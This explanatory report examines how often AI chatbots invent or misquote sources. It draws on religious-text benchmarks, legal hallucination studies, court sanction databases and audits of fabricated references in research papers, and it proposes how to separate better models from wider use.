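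Church Times (2026) reported that researchers working with the Bible Society in Britain asked secular and Christian chatbots three questions on biblical theology and three on the meaning of particular verses. The much larger AllFaith Benchmark comes from researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that their studies evaluated 27 models on 150 questions about subjects such as grief and marriage. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* describes a consistent bias in the models' advice about conversion, which encouraged movement toward some faiths and away from others.

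That bias could distort doctrine, but none of these studies measures how often models invent or misquote sources. FMG-Bench comes closer for Christianity, although its grounding score combines false citations with other faults. These studies therefore can't show how often a Catholic, Jewish, Hindu or Buddhist assistant gets its sources wrong, even if its developer restricts it to official texts. The Islamic tests can't supply those rates, because religions differ in which texts have authority and who may interpret them.

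The Talmud records opinions that the rabbis rejected alongside those they accepted. An assistant could quote a rejected opinion word for word and present it as Jewish law, which is the same mistake as citing a dissent as the ruling. Catholic teaching has an official catechism with numbered paragraphs, which should make lookup work well, but its text can change. Paragraph 2267 allowed the death penalty in rare cases until 2018, when Pope Francis revised it to call the penalty "inadmissible". An assistant restricted to an older edition would cite a genuine official text and the correct paragraph number for a teaching that the Church has since changed. Its database would need a date beside each paragraph, as a database of statutes does.

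## Are newer models and real filings showing fewer false citations?

Prompts, retrieval and outside checks would matter less if newer models stopped making false citations. When the barrister Matthew Lee began writing about British cases in February 2025, he knew of two or three and thought better technology would soon end the problem. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he writes that he was wrong. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a worldwide database of such cases, is more optimistic. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his count has fallen in each quarter of 2026 and that he largely credits better models and tools.

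Both could be partly right. Models can improve while false citations in court become more common, because more people are using them.

### What the 58% and 88% figures measured

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about US federal court cases. On questions with a known answer, ChatGPT 4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. These figures mostly measure wrong answers about cases rather than invented citations.

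The researchers drew 5,000 real cases at random from each of the three levels of federal court. Nine of their 14 tasks had answers they could look up, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the majority opinion. A model that names the wrong judge has made an error about a real case but hasn't invented a source. Only three of the nine tasks come close to testing references. In those, the model had to give a case's citation, a quotation from it, or another case that it cites.

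The other five tasks, such as stating a case's central holding, had no answer key. The researchers asked each of these questions twice, with some randomness in the model's output, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but this method misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

The models did best when asked whether a case was real, partly because they tended to say yes about any case. Schwartz also got a yes when he asked whether *Varghese* was real. When asked whether one Supreme Court case agreed with another, the models were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no substantial difference. Most federal cases are more obscure than the ones lawyers usually cite, so 58% is a poor estimate of how often even those old models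 would have erred in a typical brief.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT on the same prompts

Liu and colleagues, who built the test of legal citation checkers, also ran a better comparison of model generations. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default on free ChatGPT accounts at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They wrote the prompts by working backwards from real filings that contained false citations. One prompt was for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees.

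The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked them up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name and its place in the law reports belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, which dates from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

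The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one false citation about 94% of the time with GPT-3.5, 12% with the best GPT-4o and 49% with GPT-5.1. Errors tend to cluster, so the real rates are probably lower, but GPT-5.1 would still be risky for anyone who doesn't check its citations.

The newer models cite less famous cases, which are harder to recall, but that alone doesn't explain GPT-5.1's higher rate of false citations. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and half of the cases it cited had more than 500 later citations. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases, with a median as low as 105 later citations, yet one of them was the most accurate model tested.

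The test covers only default models on free accounts, which many people without lawyers are likely to use, and a stronger paid model might do better. GPT-5.1 is a year old, so the results don't show how models released in 2026 perform. The test also counted a real case as correct even when it didn't support the point it was cited for.

Liu's prompts also summarized the facts more neatly than many users would. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have cleaned up, with the relevant facts in order and the irrelevant ones removed. In a small experiment, they made law exam questions messier in ways typical of people without lawyers, and three models did worse. Someone who types in a long, confused story might therefore get more false citations than Liu's test found.

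Results from other tests shouldn't be treated as part of the same trend. Kalai and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini on general facts, and Thakur and colleagues tested newer models on Minecraft. Elmahjub and colleagues compared models on Islamic law, but the models were nearly the same age, so the results can't show change over time. For academic references, Naser concluded that improvement depends on the provider.

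### More than 2,300 court cases

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few in which the use of AI was unconfirmed. It had 116 cases on May 25, 2025, according to Willison (2025), and 712 by December 29, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on October 10, 2026, and Robert gives 2,334 for November 23.

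The growth seems to have ended. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November.

However, many cases enter the database late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so about 230 older decisions must have been missing then. That is much more than the drop of 86 between the first and third quarters of 2026. Late cases were still being added this autumn. The total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 decisions date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were from before October.

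The drop may therefore shrink or disappear as Charlotin adds more cases. The fourth-quarter figure looks especially low but is also the least complete. Growth has probably slowed a lot since 2025, and a real decline is plausible but not yet established.

Better models are also unlikely to have caused the early part of any decline. Courts rule well after a filing arrives, and in *Mata* the gap was nearly four months. Many decisions from the second quarter of 2026 therefore concern documents written around the turn of the year, when the free default model was probably GPT-5.1 or something close to it. In Liu's test, GPT-5.1 made more false citations than the best GPT-4o.

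Most of these cases involve people without a lawyer. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 US entries in October involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Lee's collection of 100 British entries, which includes suspected and disputed cases, 64% involved people representing themselves. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms.

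### Cases where the tool is known

Court records rarely identify the tool used. Vaquill found one named in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't be used to rank the tools by safety, because ChatGPT could lead the list just by having the most users.

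In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. Casetext had promised in 2023 that an earlier version of CoCounsel "does not make up facts". The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* as an example of a retrieval-based research system hallucinating. But the lawyer's admission doesn't show whether the search failed, the model failed to use the results, or the error came in later.

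In a British case from autumn 2026, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a precedent that didn't exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a passage saying the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Schwartz had mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine, but this AI response reportedly did come from a search.

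In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer said her sources included Casetext and vLex, but the Fifth Circuit did not determine which of them produced the errors. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty in February 2026 and said the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming.

Penalties are a poor measure of how badly a tool failed, because courts also punish what lawyers do after someone spots the problem. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said they might have received a lighter sanction if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law that went with them, and the judge called this a coverup. That case has the largest sum in the US lawyer entries, $110,204.38,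 compared with a median of $3,000. These sums include legal fees as well as fines.

### Invented references in research papers

The court records don't show how many filings there were in total, but the number of papers at a scientific conference is known, so researchers can calculate the share with false citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Software compared the titles in the reference lists with scholarly databases and flagged 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 295 had at least one invented or badly corrupted reference. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the last conference of that year.

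The researchers used the same method for both years, so better detection doesn't explain the increase. They call their count a minimum because they looked mainly at references to certain conferences and preprints. They also caution that AI doesn't cause every faulty reference, since authors can copy one from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, had scanned 4,841 papers, and the references came from 53 of them, about 1%. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, but one of the invented references listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". Ansari, who classified the references alone, judged 66 to be entirely made up and 27 to mix real and false details.

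Naser found a much smaller share of complete inventions than GPTZero did, but the difference may come mostly from their methods. GPTZero looked for references it couldn't verify, which made it more likely to find complete inventions, while Naser's software gave partial credit to any similar title.

One of the 100 references had already appeared in an early version of someone else's paper, and Ansari thinks a model may have learned it there. If so, invented references can enter the training text, and later models may reproduce them as consistently as real ones. Repeating a prompt and comparing the answers would not expose such an error.

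*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. The researchers tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in a sample of published biomedical papers, 0.39% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The researchers estimate that these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

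This is better evidence than a list of known cases because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error. It also shows that existing review misses most invented references. Among preprints the researchers traced to a journal, about 85% of the invented references were still there after publication.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, the same time that Liu's test found the lowest rate of false legal citations. The two studies cover different fields, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern would fit use growing faster than models improved. The researchers offer another explanation, that AI search and research assistants had begun to supply references automatically.

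### Why the counts can't give an error rate

A case enters Charlotin's database only if someone drafts a filing with AI, the draft contains a false citation, nobody removes it, and a court notices it and writes about it. The number of recorded cases is the number of filings multiplied by the chance of each step. The table uses made-up figures to show how the count can mislead.

| | First year | Wider use, better models | Courts record fewer cases |
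| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of those drafts with a false citation | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those filed uncorrected | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those that a court records | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 150 | 50 |

In the second column, the share of AI drafts with a false citation halves, but the number of recorded cases rises by 50%. In the third, the number of recorded cases halves even though the models are no better.

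Several of these quantities are changing at once. In a survey of law firms' summer associates cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake cases, which raises the count, but lawyers also have more reason to check before filing, which lowers it. The recent fall may therefore be due to this checking rather than to better models.

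The number of correct filings is also unknown. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." His view carries some weight because he has built a citation checker and would benefit if people thought the problem was large. Lou and Shin note that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year, or about 15 million, involve someone without a lawyer. The 885 entries are very few by comparison, but many of those cases need no legal brief, and nobody knows how many of the briefs involved AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

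Even the audits of papers don't measure how often models invent references. On arXiv, 0.39% of references were invented. That would be about 8% of the model suggestions that authors kept if models had suggested 5% of all references, but about 1% if they had suggested 40%.

### How to separate better models from wider use

Researchers could adapt Zhao and colleagues' reference audit to court filings. They would take a random sample from the same courts for each quarter, starting before ChatGPT's release, and check every citation in the same way. The results would then not be affected by courts getting better at noticing fakes. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, researchers would need about 4,700 filings from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%.

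They would also need to know which filings involved AI, and ideally which model. Some courts already require people to disclose AI use, but not everyone will comply, so anonymous surveys would be a useful check. If invented cases became rarer per AI-assisted filing, either the models or the checking would have improved, whereas a drop only in the rate across all filings might just mean that people were using AI less.

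To test the models themselves, researchers could rerun Liu and colleagues' 92 prompts on each new default model, adding messier versions like those people without lawyers write. They should run every prompt with web search on and off. If false citations fell with search off, the models themselves would have improved, but if they fell only with search on, the improvement would depend on retrieval, which is one of the remedies better models are supposed to make unnecessary.
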